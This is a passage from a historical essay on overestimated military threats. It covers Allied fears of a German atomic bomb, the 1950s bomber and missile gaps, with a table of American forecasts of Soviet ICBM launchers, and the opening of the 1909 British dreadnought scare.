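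The American workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and some 485,000 people worked on the project in total. Germany's treatment of its few bomb theorists shows that it was not racing to build a bomb. Two of Weizsäcker's students, Paul Müller and Karl-Heinz Höcker, did most of the theoretical work after the first reports, but the army drafted both in 1941 and sent them to the front as ordinary soldiers. Müller died in Russia, while Höcker was able to return to his research.

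The German regime could find resources for a huge weapons project when it believed in the weapon, so a shortage of money does not explain the difference. Germany spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, 200 times what it spent on uranium. Popp and his co-authors estimate that this burdened the German economy about as much as the Manhattan Project burdened the American one. Some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced labourers worked on the rocket, and a third of them died.

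Materials were a harder limit. Separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium took up most of the Manhattan Project's money and labour, and German attempts went badly. Harteck's group spent two years on a heated separation column before giving it up in 1941, because it barely separated the isotopes in the only practical uranium gas. They then turned to centrifuges, which never got beyond the experimental stage. A plutonium bomb needed less industry, but it required a large reactor. The heavy water plant in occupied Norway at first made 10 kilograms a month, and Harteck's improved process eventually raised this to 180. The first American heavy water reactor used about 6,300 kilograms, or 35 months' output at the higher rate. That reactor was so weak that, at the usual yield of three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, it would have taken about 73 years to make enough for one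 bomb.

Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb during the war. It might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started a determined programme by about mid-1940, though this was very unlikely. The danger was therefore remote but real in 1940, when hardly anyone in Washington was acting on it. By the summer of 1942, when the Americans were most afraid, no German decision could have produced a bomb in time.

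After the war some of the physicists gave another reason for their failure, that they had not wanted to succeed. In August 1945 ten German scientists heard the news of Hiroshima while interned at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence had hidden microphones. Weizsäcker told the others that they had failed because none of the physicists, on principle, had wanted to build a bomb. Hahn said he did not believe this, and Erich Bagge, a younger colleague, called the claim absurd.

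Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, defends a milder version, in which Heisenberg was relieved to be spared a choice between building a bomb for Hitler and risking his life by refusing. Heisenberg told the others at Farm Hall that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, treats the talk of principle as the beginning of a legend. Whatever the motives, the Allies were racing a project that had not asked for the resources to build a bomb.

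### What the Allies could have known

American fear of a German bomb was greatest in mid-1942. On 22 June Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he argued, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. He had no intelligence reports on the German effort and, in the same memorandum, asked for more work to obtain them.

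Compton's argument was mirror-imaging, and it was half right. The Germans knew that bombs were possible, but they judged the task harder and riskier than the Americans did, and Compton had no evidence about their judgement. The argument also supported the faster American programme he wanted, though he seems to have believed it. James Conant, Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey, also leaders of the American work, gave similar warnings about German scientists and their head start.

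Scientific libraries had better evidence. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people any bomb programme would have needed. Peierls went through this literature for the British in the first years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, another émigré physicist, surveyed the previous six months or so of German papers and found little to alarm them. Soviet scientists also concluded that Germany was not working on a bomb, based on a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg had edited from a 1942 symposium.

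An enemy could fake this sort of evidence. Fuchs warned, probably in late 1941, that a harmless-looking German paper on separating isotopes might be meant to mislead. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, read a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a point decisive for the American programme. He too cautioned that the ignorance might be faked.

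They had good reason to be careful, because the Americans were willing to use the same kind of deception. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, learned in June 1944 that the authorities had caught some German agents. In a comment on *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013), his biographer Stan Norris recounts that Groves had a false message sent to Berlin through them. It named people at certain universities as working on atomic energy, though none of them had anything to do with the project. Groves thought a small academic effort would be more believable than none. The German journals also seemed to show a small academic effort, which in Germany's case was real.

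In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that nobody abroad was publishing on fission or citing his discovery that uranium-238 sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. He correctly inferred from this silence that the Americans were working on a nuclear programme.

Flerov's inference from the silence worked because fission had been the most exciting subject in physics, and he knew that an important result should have drawn replies. The Germans could have noticed the same silence, but if they did, they made little of it. In early 1945 they were still sending questions about American heavy water to an agent the FBI controlled. Wellerstein notes that the Americans had by then built enormous reactors that did not use heavy water.

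Besides reading journals, the British received reports from Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany and spied for MI6, the British secret intelligence service. According to *The Griffin*, a 1986 book by Arnold Kramish, he kept the British informed about the uranium project and told them when the Germans gave up on a bomb. If so, somebody in London may have known this in 1942, as the American programme was moving into production.

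The evidence for this is thin. The physicist Harry Lustig, in *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects for an Atomic Bomb?*, writes that Kramish's revelations are understandably poorly documented and notes that Rosbaud's name hardly appears elsewhere. In 1986 the US government removed from a physics library 15 letters between Rosbaud and Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who had investigated the German project. When Rosbaud's family later sued for his file, MI6 would not admit that it had one. It is easier to accept that Rosbaud was a British source than to accept any particular claim about what he reported in 1942 or who read it.

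British intelligence had stronger evidence for its conclusion, at the end of 1943, that the German work was making no real progress. It could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily for a man running a secret weapons programme, and it saw no attempt to build the huge plants that a bomb would need. It passed its conclusion on to the Americans.

### Why Groves did not accept the British view

Groves answered in a January 1944 memorandum to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington. He agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but he called the British evidence "indirect and negative" and would not treat the conclusion as final. There were repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and its scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. Groves wanted both explained before he could safely disregard the threat.

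Germany was accumulating heavy water, and according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the only use anybody could think of for it was to produce a chain reaction. But a chain reaction could be part of either a laboratory experiment or a bomb programme. Groves feared that the Germans might use forced labour and ignore safety in order to make plutonium quickly. The V-2 factories show that the regime was willing to do both, though it was not doing so with uranium.

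Wrongly trusting the British would also have been much worse for Groves than wrongly doubting them. Germany might destroy London if he trusted them in error, while needless doubt would only continue spending that was already under way. But no evidence available from outside Germany could have met the standard that Groves set.

Heisenberg later claimed that when he visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, he had hoped to discourage the Allies as well from working on a bomb. Reed doubts that this would have worked even if the story were true. The Allies would probably have taken an assurance that German physicists were not building a bomb as disinformation, and might have worked harder because of it.

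Groves also had a self-serving reason not to rule out a German bomb, since he could justify almost anything he wanted for the project as long as one remained possible. His memorandum cannot show how much this influenced him, because he would have written much the same thing whether he sincerely feared a German bomb or was using the possibility to get what he wanted.

Other officials were already describing the race differently. In February 1944 the war secretary, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. When he briefed some of the same men in June, he said the country had been in a serious race early in the effort. Bush added that, with Allied bombers hitting German industry, the Americans were probably well ahead.

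In the autumn of 1943 Groves created the Alsos mission, a unit of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out what the Germans had done. Its scientific head was Goudsmit, whose team examined captured papers and laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In late November 1944 he concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. He still wanted confirmation, and Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945. By the end of 1944 at least one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had left Los Alamos because his reason for being there no longer applied.

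The Allies therefore kept acting on the belief for about three years after the German army had withdrawn from the project. In the first two years they had scattered evidence that the belief was false, some of it good. In the third they had a considered British judgement that it was false. Groves thought this judgement was probably correct but declined to rely on it.

### Would the bomb have come later?

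Belfield suggests that the fear of Germany brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. He argues that the United States would not have rushed to build it if so many scientists had not pressed for it and volunteered, and that such large spending would have been harder to justify in peacetime. Walker agrees that the fear was important but does not estimate how much later the bomb would have come without it. He writes that without the German project and credible reports of it, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards.

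Walker's claim concerns a world in which the Germans posed no threat at all. To find out what the mistake did, one has to leave the German project as it was and imagine that the Allies knew the truth about it. In 1940 or 1941 the truth would have alarmed them. The German army controlled a fission programme, had Heisenberg working on it, knew of both routes to a bomb and had captured the only large heavy water plant in the world. Roosevelt could have approved the American programme of October 1941 on accurate information. (Whether the scientists were right to press for it on the information they had is a separate matter.)

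If Roosevelt had learned in early 1942 that the German army was giving up its atomic project, the Americans could still have slowed down cheaply. They had not yet moved from research to production, and they did not break ground for the first big enrichment plant at Oak Ridge until February 1943.

The Americans would have had reasons to go on even if they had known the state of the German project. British work had shown that a bomb was feasible, whatever the Germans were doing. The United States was also at war with Japan, and Reed writes that the Americans expanded their programme because they expected nuclear weapons to be decisive if the war lasted long enough. German leaders could also have changed their minds, and in 1942 nobody in Washington knew that it was already too late for them to build a bomb in time.

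The MAUD report gave the Americans a reason, independent of Germany, to build a bomb. But it is weaker evidence against Belfield if fear of a Nazi bomb led Frisch and Peierls to write the memorandum behind it. Popp and colleagues attribute the memorandum to pure scientific curiosity. However, both men were refugees who dreaded a Nazi bomb, and that fear probably influenced what they chose to calculate in the spring of 1940.

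There is also evidence that the Americans would have slowed down. Bush told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they planned to use the bomb against Japan instead of Germany. They also paid heavily for speed, building three kinds of enrichment plant at Oak Ridge as well as reactors to make plutonium at Hanford, Washington. With more time, they could have tried one method first and saved a great deal of money.

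Even a modest delay to the bomb programme might have led to a much longer one. The first test took place in July 1945, and Japan surrendered in August. If the programme had run a year behind, the war might have ended before it produced a bomb, and Congress would have had to decide whether to keep funding a very expensive project. This is the most persuasive part of Belfield's case because it assumes only a small change in 1942.

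A decade's delay, which would put the first bomb in the mid-1950s, is still a lot to claim. Soviet interest is a weaker objection than it looks. Flerov had guessed at an American programme by 1942, but the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949 with the help of secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project, and Walker finds it hard to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without that project and Hiroshima. However, the United States could have feared a Soviet bomb before one existed. By the late 1940s it had a new rival with capable physicists, and the MAUD report had already set out how a bomb might be made. A delay of a few years seems plausible, but a decade would require the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all to leave the weapon unbuilt through the first years of the Cold War, each trusting the other two to do the same.

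## The bomber gap and the missile gap

By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and American intelligence agencies had to judge how soon it could deliver them to the United States. They twice overestimated how quickly it would build a large force to do so. From 1955 they expected hundreds of long-range bombers, and from late 1957 they expected hundreds of ICBMs. Politicians called the supposed Soviet leads the bomber gap and the missile gap. The United States had started most of its missile programmes before the alarm over missiles began, so the forecasts cannot account for all of the American build-up of those years.

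### Bombers over Moscow

On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow watched a new jet bomber, the M-4 or "Bison", fly past in formations of ten, nine and nine. According to a chapter by Fred Kaplan reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap, Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as these 28 aircraft, and therefore that Soviet factories were working much faster than anyone had thought.

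The fly-past seemed to confirm a calculation that the Air Force was already making about the Fili plant in Moscow, which built all the Bisons. Americans could not enter the plant but could watch its runway. New bombers flew to a nearby air base and never came back, so observers did not have to tell take-offs from landings. Analysts worked out the plant's floor space from wartime German reconnaissance photographs. They assumed that the plant used this space efficiently and ran two shifts, and they applied a "learning curve", a rule that American aircraft companies used to predict how output rises with experience. They also assumed that a second plant would open once Fili reached its peak. From this they predicted about 500 bombers by the early 1960s.

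Nobody had seen the second shift or the second plant. But American targeting studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to attack all the targets analysts believed it wanted to hit. The production figure and the assumption about Soviet aims therefore seemed to support each other.

CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the mistake by reading tail numbers in photographs of the bombers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each aircraft was made, and the time between those dates was too short for the plant to have built bombers with the missing numbers. The economists concluded that the Fili plant made Bisons in batches of five, whereas the Air Force had assumed ten. The Air Force answered that the sample was too small to outweigh the fly-past and its other evidence.

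Accounts differ on what ended the dispute. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, credits CIA analysis of aircraft factories, which used photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. Kaplan writes that the two sides were still deadlocked in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and that the agencies then dropped the large bomber forecasts because they could suppose that Moscow had chosen missiles instead. Both accounts may be right, since the CIA had good evidence against the forecast and Sputnik let the Air Force abandon it without changing its view of Soviet aims.

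Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies forecast 700 to 800 heavy bombers. Garthoff writes that the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 converted into tankers for refuelling other aircraft. These totals cover both Soviet heavy bombers, the M-4 and the propeller-driven Tu-95. Belfield, in *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, counts only 30 M-4s in 1956 and 93 ever built. If he is right, the Soviet Union must have flown nearly all its M-4s over Moscow in July 1955, or flown some aircraft past twice, as a few analysts later suspected.

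Congress responded in 1956 by voting the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, mainly to buy long-range B-52 bombers faster. This extra money is much better evidence of a speed-up caused by the bomber gap than the American build-up to more than 2,500 bombers. Belfield overstates the effect of the false estimates by describing that whole build-up as a response to them. Most of those aircraft were medium-range B-47s, which the Air Force had been buying in large numbers since the Korean War.

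### Sputnik, the Gaither Report and Khrushchev's boasts

American forecasts of the first Soviet ICBMs were more accurate before the scare than during it. Garthoff notes that between October 1954 and March 1957, intelligence agencies expected the first missiles to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. After the Soviet ICBM test of August 1957 and Sputnik that October, they moved the date forward to 1958 or 1959. The test and the satellite proved that Soviet engineers could build a very large rocket, but gave little evidence of how many missiles Soviet factories would make.

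Air Force intelligence was alarmed even before Sputnik. On 30 September 1957 a special panel told the Air Force chief of staff that by 1963 the Soviet Union could aim three missiles at every base of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers. The panel warned that Soviet leaders might then think they could start a general war with little risk of serious retaliation.

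A second warning reached Eisenhower on 7 November. He had asked a committee under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired RAND's board, for advice on protecting civilians and making American forces less vulnerable to a surprise attack. The Gaither Report warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy SAC's bombers on the ground. It called for many more missiles, better protection for the bombers and fallout shelters across the country. The programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it for civil defence. The report was secret, but newspapers published its main findings before the end of the year.

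Gaither's committee based its forecast of the Soviet force on the intelligence estimates. According to Kaplan, the committee could not have known that the agencies had carried over the number 500 from their bomber forecasts.

Khrushchev's boasts frightened the public and also influenced two of the CIA's best missile analysts. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". In June of that year, Proctor and Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch working on guided missiles, assessed such statements in a paper. According to Parkinson and Potter, Proctor and Inlow accepted as fact that mass production had begun, so they used as evidence a claim that the CIA was supposed to check.

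The Soviet Union was putting most of its effort into developing a better missile. Its first ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and needed railway lines and enormous launch facilities. Its fuel had to be kept extremely cold and could not stay in the missile for long. American intelligence later concluded that, around 1958, Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s and speed up development of a smaller successor. The Soviet Union also deployed hundreds of shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe.

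### How "could build" became "will have"

The agencies began by estimating how many missiles the Soviet Union could produce. By 1958 the Air Force knew the floor space of Soviet missile factories from U-2 photographs, and it used much the same method as it had for the Bison bomber. It assumed that the Soviets would use the space efficiently, build missiles faster as they gained experience, and add factories later. It estimated about 500 missiles, roughly the same number it had estimated for the Bison.

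Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, testified in 1959 that the Soviet Union "could have a 3-to-1 missile superiority in the near future". By October 1960 John F. Kennedy was more definite. He said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us" in missiles and space, as Thielmann records in his Arms Control Association article.

In February 1960 the agencies switched to probable figures, which made it harder to separate what the Soviet Union could build from what it was expected to build. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low end of the new range matched the output of one factory, and the high end the output of two. The agencies had accepted that Moscow was not running a crash programme, but they still based their figures largely on what its factories could produce. Because the figures were now presented as probable, readers had good reason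 to take them as a prediction.

The change also made the lower figures look like a political trick. A few days after McElroy's successor, Thomas Gates, announced it to Congress, Lyndon Johnson opened a Senate hearing to find out, he said, "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Allen Dulles, the CIA director, answered that his analysts had not simply adopted a new yardstick but had learned more about the Soviet programme. Johnson and his colleagues remained sceptical. It was an election year, Johnson was a leading Democrat, and the lower estimate came at a convenient time for the Republican administration. Dulles had also learned much less than he suggested, since neither he nor anyone else in Washington had identified a single operational launch site.

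### Belief inside RAND

Ellsberg's colleagues at RAND believed the forecasts. Belfield quotes Ellsberg recalling secret estimates of several hundred Soviet ICBMs, "almost certainly by 1960–61", with thousands to follow later in the decade. Ellsberg worked seventy hours a week in his first summer, 1958, to catch up on RAND's secret studies. His colleagues talked about little else at lunch, and the lights stayed on all night because people came in at all hours. When a former teacher accused him of selling out for a high salary, he said he would gladly have worked there without pay.

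Ellsberg published this account almost sixty years later, when he had good reason to stress how thoroughly he had been misled. The belief is easier to credit, however, because he and Alain Enthoven, the two youngest members of their department, did not join RAND's extremely generous retirement plan. Neither expected to live long enough to collect.

RAND's analysts were capable and had top-level security clearances, but they did not know that the forecasts were in dispute. According to Kaplan, the CIA stopped giving National Intelligence Estimates to contractors after 1958. That year's estimate, the last RAND received, was the most alarming of all. From 1959 the Army and Navy dissented with much lower figures, but RAND got its numbers from the Air Force, or sometimes from SAC, whose intelligence officers thought the Air Force was too optimistic. George Keegan, one of SAC's intelligence chiefs,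 claimed in briefings that the Soviets had hidden missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

RAND's strategists used sensitivity analysis, which means changing an important assumption to see whether the conclusion still holds. They tested their conclusions against Soviet forces of 250 missiles and then 150, which seemed cautious to people who had read only of 500. The method was sound, but they did not know that the Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 in mid-1961, the only official estimate that would have changed their answer. With so few missiles, Kaplan argues, the Soviet Union could not have seriously threatened SAC before mid-1963, and by then the United States would have missiles in submarines and protected silos.

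Albert Wohlstetter, then at RAND, made the most influential public case for alarm. "The Delicate Balance of Terror", his January 1959 article, argued that deterrence depended on whether enough American weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back, not on how many missiles each side had. This good argument did not require the Soviet Union to have more missiles than the United States. But how soon American bombers would be in danger did depend on the number of Soviet missiles, and Wohlstetter relied on the same inflated estimates of that number as everyone else at RAND.

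### Looking for missiles that were not there

The earliest strong evidence against the forecasts was the small number of Soviet tests. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM firings. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who hoped to run for president, did not believe this count. On 6 August he brought Thomas Lanphier to see Dulles. Lanphier was an executive at Convair, which made Atlas, the first American ICBM. He told Dulles that the real number was much higher and that Dulles's own staff were misleading him.

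An interagency committee investigated Lanphier's claim and found nothing to support it. His Air Force sources had perhaps counted tests of shorter-range missiles, which the same American radar in Turkey could detect. But Lanphier had reasonably pointed out that the Soviet Union could hardly have tested its missile only six times and be about to deploy 100, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 test flights before it was ready for service. He concluded that the CIA had missed some tests. Over the following months, Dulles's staff slowly and reluctantly concluded instead that the forecast was wrong.

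In August 1959 a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland, of Hughes Aircraft, found that there had been 15 Soviet test firings since its last meeting, rather than the 20 to 30 it had predicted. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, but still thought that 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962. The agencies had also disagreed about a long pause in testing in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought that the missile had problems, while the Air Force thought that Soviet engineers had stopped testing because it had no problems and were already deploying it.

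The search for launch sites produced even less. The Air Force had withheld its own list of suspected sites from the other agencies. After Dulles ordered the agencies to pool their evidence, a working group reviewed about 95 places in the spring of 1960. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and classed four others as possible and none as probable.

Inlow then used what American contractors had told the CIA about building missile bases to estimate what a large Soviet programme would require. A force of 500 would need numerous factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000. This made the lack of evidence more significant, because analysts might overlook a few launch pads in a country the size of the Soviet Union but were much less likely to miss so many workers.

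They still could not be sure, because U-2s had photographed only part of the country. Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly because he hoped for an arms agreement. He later allowed them again, but the flights over the Soviet Union ended after the Soviets shot down and captured Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960. Powers's targets had included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two of the most important suspected sites.

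Satellites replaced the U-2 sooner than the CIA had hoped. Eisenhower approved the agency's CORONA satellite programme in February 1958, and after a long series of failures, a satellite returned usable film in August 1960. It had photographed more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Its pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but analysts needed broad coverage more than detail to show that the Soviet Union had no large missile force.

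Two other sources helped to explain why they were finding so little. In October 1960 an unfamiliar Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. As the CIA worked out what had happened, it realised that the Soviet Union was already testing a successor to the SS-6. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began meeting British and American officers. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev had practically no ICBMs, though he warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many.

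The CIA was already reviewing its figures when it wrote *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) on 8 May, eight days before it circulated Penkovsky's report about the hoax, so his word alone did not change the estimate. His evidence mattered because it agreed with the small number of tests, the photographs that showed no deployed missiles and the arrival of a new missile. After reading the first report, Inlow recognised that the old evidence for large-scale deployment "really hadn't been much".

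### Four missiles or twenty-five?

As Ellsberg remembered the corrected estimate, the Soviets had "exactly four" ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, while the United States had about forty. Belfield repeats the figure and dates the estimate to 7 June 1961. The documents don't support that date or the claim that officials had settled on four.

On 7 June, the agencies issued CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961. That figure reduced the supposed missile gap but did not eliminate it. A later document published by the Office of the Historian shows that intelligence officials came to doubt this range over the summer and called it "probably too high". On 21 September, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) explicitly revised the June estimate, lowering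 it to 10 to 25 launchers.

The agencies chose a range because they had good coverage of only a little more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The low end allowed for a few launchers at the test range and one other site, perhaps Plesetsk. The high end allowed for sites they had not found. They thought Plesetsk might have "as few as two" launchers, but said four or more were also possible. The CIA established the figure of four for the whole country only after studying the Soviet programme through the 1960s. Ellsberg may have heard it in a briefing in 1961, but the agencies had not agreed on it at the time.

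The table tracks what the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1961, except that the September 1961 majority figure is for September itself. Most of the figures come from Parkinson and Potter, but Garthoff is the source for 1957 and the CIA briefing notes are the source for August 1960. The Soviet counts are the ones the CIA later established, and the last American figure is Ellsberg's.

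| Date of estimate | CIA or majority forecast | Air Force forecast | Soviet launchers at the time | American ICBMs at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | up to 500 | none | none |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | the first in service | a few |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 4 | a few |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 4 | a few dozen at most |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 | about 40 |

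The Army and Navy did best, expecting 50 in August 1960 and only "a few" by June 1961. They may have been partly lucky, since the Navy's intelligence chief had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

Even in September 1961, the Air Force cited Moscow's "aggressive foreign policy" as one reason it expected a larger Soviet force, but Khrushchev might have behaved the same way if he was bluffing.

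The difference between 4 and 25 Soviet missiles affects Ellsberg's argument. The United States was ahead by ten to one with the Soviet total at four, but would have been ahead by less than two to one had it been 25. But the agencies judged that even 25 launchers posed only a limited threat to nuclear forces based in the United States. Ellsberg was therefore right, whichever figure he saw, that Moscow had passed up its chance to disarm the United States with missiles.

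### Did the alarm cause the build-up?

Most of the American missile programs began before the fear of a missile gap. Convair had been developing Atlas since the early 1950s, and Eisenhower gave ICBMs the highest national priority in September 1955. The Air Force began Titan, a second ICBM, that year in case Atlas failed. The Navy began work in 1956 on Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from underwater. The first Atlas test flight failed on 11 June 1957, more than two months before the Soviet Union announced its successful ICBM test.

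Fear of Soviet missiles also contributed to these early decisions, but at that stage it was based on better forecasts and a roughly correct view of Soviet progress. American radar in Turkey was detecting Soviet missile tests by 1955, and intelligence agencies were predicting the first Soviet ICBMs for about the right year.

The Atlas schedule offers a check on how much the later alarm sped up deployment. In November 1957, according to Kaplan, the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. If Ellsberg's figure of about forty ICBMs in the autumn of 1961 is right, the Air Force was behind that plan, which was made before extra money could have had much effect. Factories and launch sites take years to build, so extra money in 1958 could do little to speed up missiles due in 1960.

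Polaris and Minuteman are better examples of a sprint. After Sputnik, the Navy moved the target date for its first Polaris submarine from 1963 to 1960, and met it. Minuteman, a smaller ICBM that used solid fuel and could be kept ready to fire in its silo, won approval in February 1958, at the height of the alarm. Air Force engineers had been working on the idea before Sputnik, but without the alarm they might have waited much longer for the money. Bird and Bird write that the apparent success of the Soviet missile and satellite programmes led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

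Some of this would have happened even with perfect intelligence. The Soviet Union had been the first to test an ICBM and to put a satellite into orbit. A president who knew that it would have only four launchers in 1961 would still have faced a frightened public and Congress, and he would also have known that a better Soviet missile was coming. The false forecasts mattered most to people who wanted to go further than Eisenhower did.

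Eisenhower gave the Gaither committee part of what it asked for. He added Atlas squadrons, put more money into Polaris and let SAC spread its bombers over more bases and keep more of them ready to take off. He refused the national shelter programme and at first approved far fewer extra missiles than the committee wanted. In 1958 he had his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, find out why the predicted bomber gap had not appeared. Goodpaster reported that the old forecasts had relied on a second factory that did not exist and on mistaken production rates. This made Eisenhower more willing to resist the new alarm about missiles.

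Eisenhower could not explain his confidence in public without revealing the U-2. When Senator Symington gave him a letter in August 1958 warning that the CIA was misleading him, Eisenhower replied only that Symington's Air Force sources could not know everything that more senior officials knew. He looked complacent to Democrats who did not know about the flights.

The Air Force benefited from the alarm but accepted only some of the proposed remedies. It welcomed more bases and the practice of keeping some bombers in the air, which pilots enjoyed. Constant flying also wore out aircraft sooner, which let the Air Force ask for new ones. It rejected underground shelters for its bombers, although RAND and the Gaither committee had recommended them. Its officers objected that shelters might cost $10 billion and might not work. Kaplan thinks their real reason was that sheltered bombers would weaken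 the case for the measures they preferred. The Air Force would probably have taken the shelters more seriously if it had cared only about surviving a surprise attack, but that does not mean its leaders had invented the danger.

The missile gap gave the Democrats an issue for the 1960 election, and Kennedy's claims about it were less dishonest than they look now. When he said in October 1960 that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s, the CIA was forecasting 150 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, more than twice the 65 Atlas missiles the United States had planned for that year. But he left out how uncertain the forecasts were and how far they had already fallen. Thielmann also faults him for implying that a new president could quickly change the missile balance.

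Belfield estimates that the missile gap brought forward the development and stockpiling of American ICBMs by around five years. This is implausible for development, since Atlas entered service in September 1959 and would hardly have been delayed until 1964 without the alarm. The estimate is more plausible for the size of the stockpile. But the Soviet force had reached about 200 launchers by the mid-1960s, so even a well-informed American government would have had a reason to build a substantial force within a few years. More plausibly, the false forecasts brought Minuteman forward by a year or two and made it easier to argue for very large numbers of missiles. The number to buy was still largely undecided when Kennedy took office in January 1961 and inherited both the missile programme and the forecasts.

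## British naval fears in 1909 and American missile fears in the 1970s

During the missile gap, the Soviet Union had barely begun to deploy the ICBMs that Americans feared. In two other alarms, the rival was already building in quantity. In 1909 Germany was enlarging its fleet, and the British Admiralty, which ran the navy, thought Germany might soon overtake Britain in modern battleships. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was multiplying its warheads, and many American officials and experts thought Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American missiles in their silos. But both alarms depended on when the danger would arrive, and the predicted dates were too early.

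### Counting dreadnoughts

HMS *Dreadnought*, a British battleship completed in 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns, far more heavy guns than earlier battleships. According to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*, it made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. This cut Britain's lead over its rivals to a single ship and gave Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German naval build-up, a new chance to catch up. Ships of the new type became known as dreadnoughts. The British usually also counted battle cruisers as dreadnoughts, since these had similar guns, though they were faster and had thinner armour.

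The British public judged its safety by the "two-power standard", which called for the navy to have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two naval powers combined. A dreadnought took at least two years to build, so ministers had to decide in 1909 how many Britain would need in 1912.

Germany published its building timetable in its Fleet Laws, which led the Admiralty to expect 13 German dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. In the autumn of 1908 the Admiralty learned that German yards had received early orders for ships not due to be started until April 1909. *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, by the historian Matthew Seligmann, traces where this information came from. Captain Herbert Heath, the naval attaché in Berlin, confirmed a German newspaper's report of the orders. Trevor Dawson, an executive at the British arms firm Vickers, went to Danzig in February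 1909 to see for himself. When the shipyard refused to let him in, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work on a battleship's keel had already begun.

The early orders alarmed the Admiralty because it already believed that Germany's capacity to build battleships was growing. Since 1905 its attachés had reported that German shipyards were expanding and that Krupp, which made the German navy's heavy guns, was building huge new workshops. Guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so Krupp's output limited how fast Germany could finish battleships. In July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish each within three years. The Admiralty put Britain's own maximum at six a year.

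The Admiralty assumed that Germany would finish early any ships it began early. On that assumption, Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912, or 21 if it ordered early again the following year, while Britain would have 16 without extra orders. The Spectator (1909) reported that Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, had warned that Germany might have 17 as early as July 1911. Even the minister presenting the Admiralty's case did not believe this.

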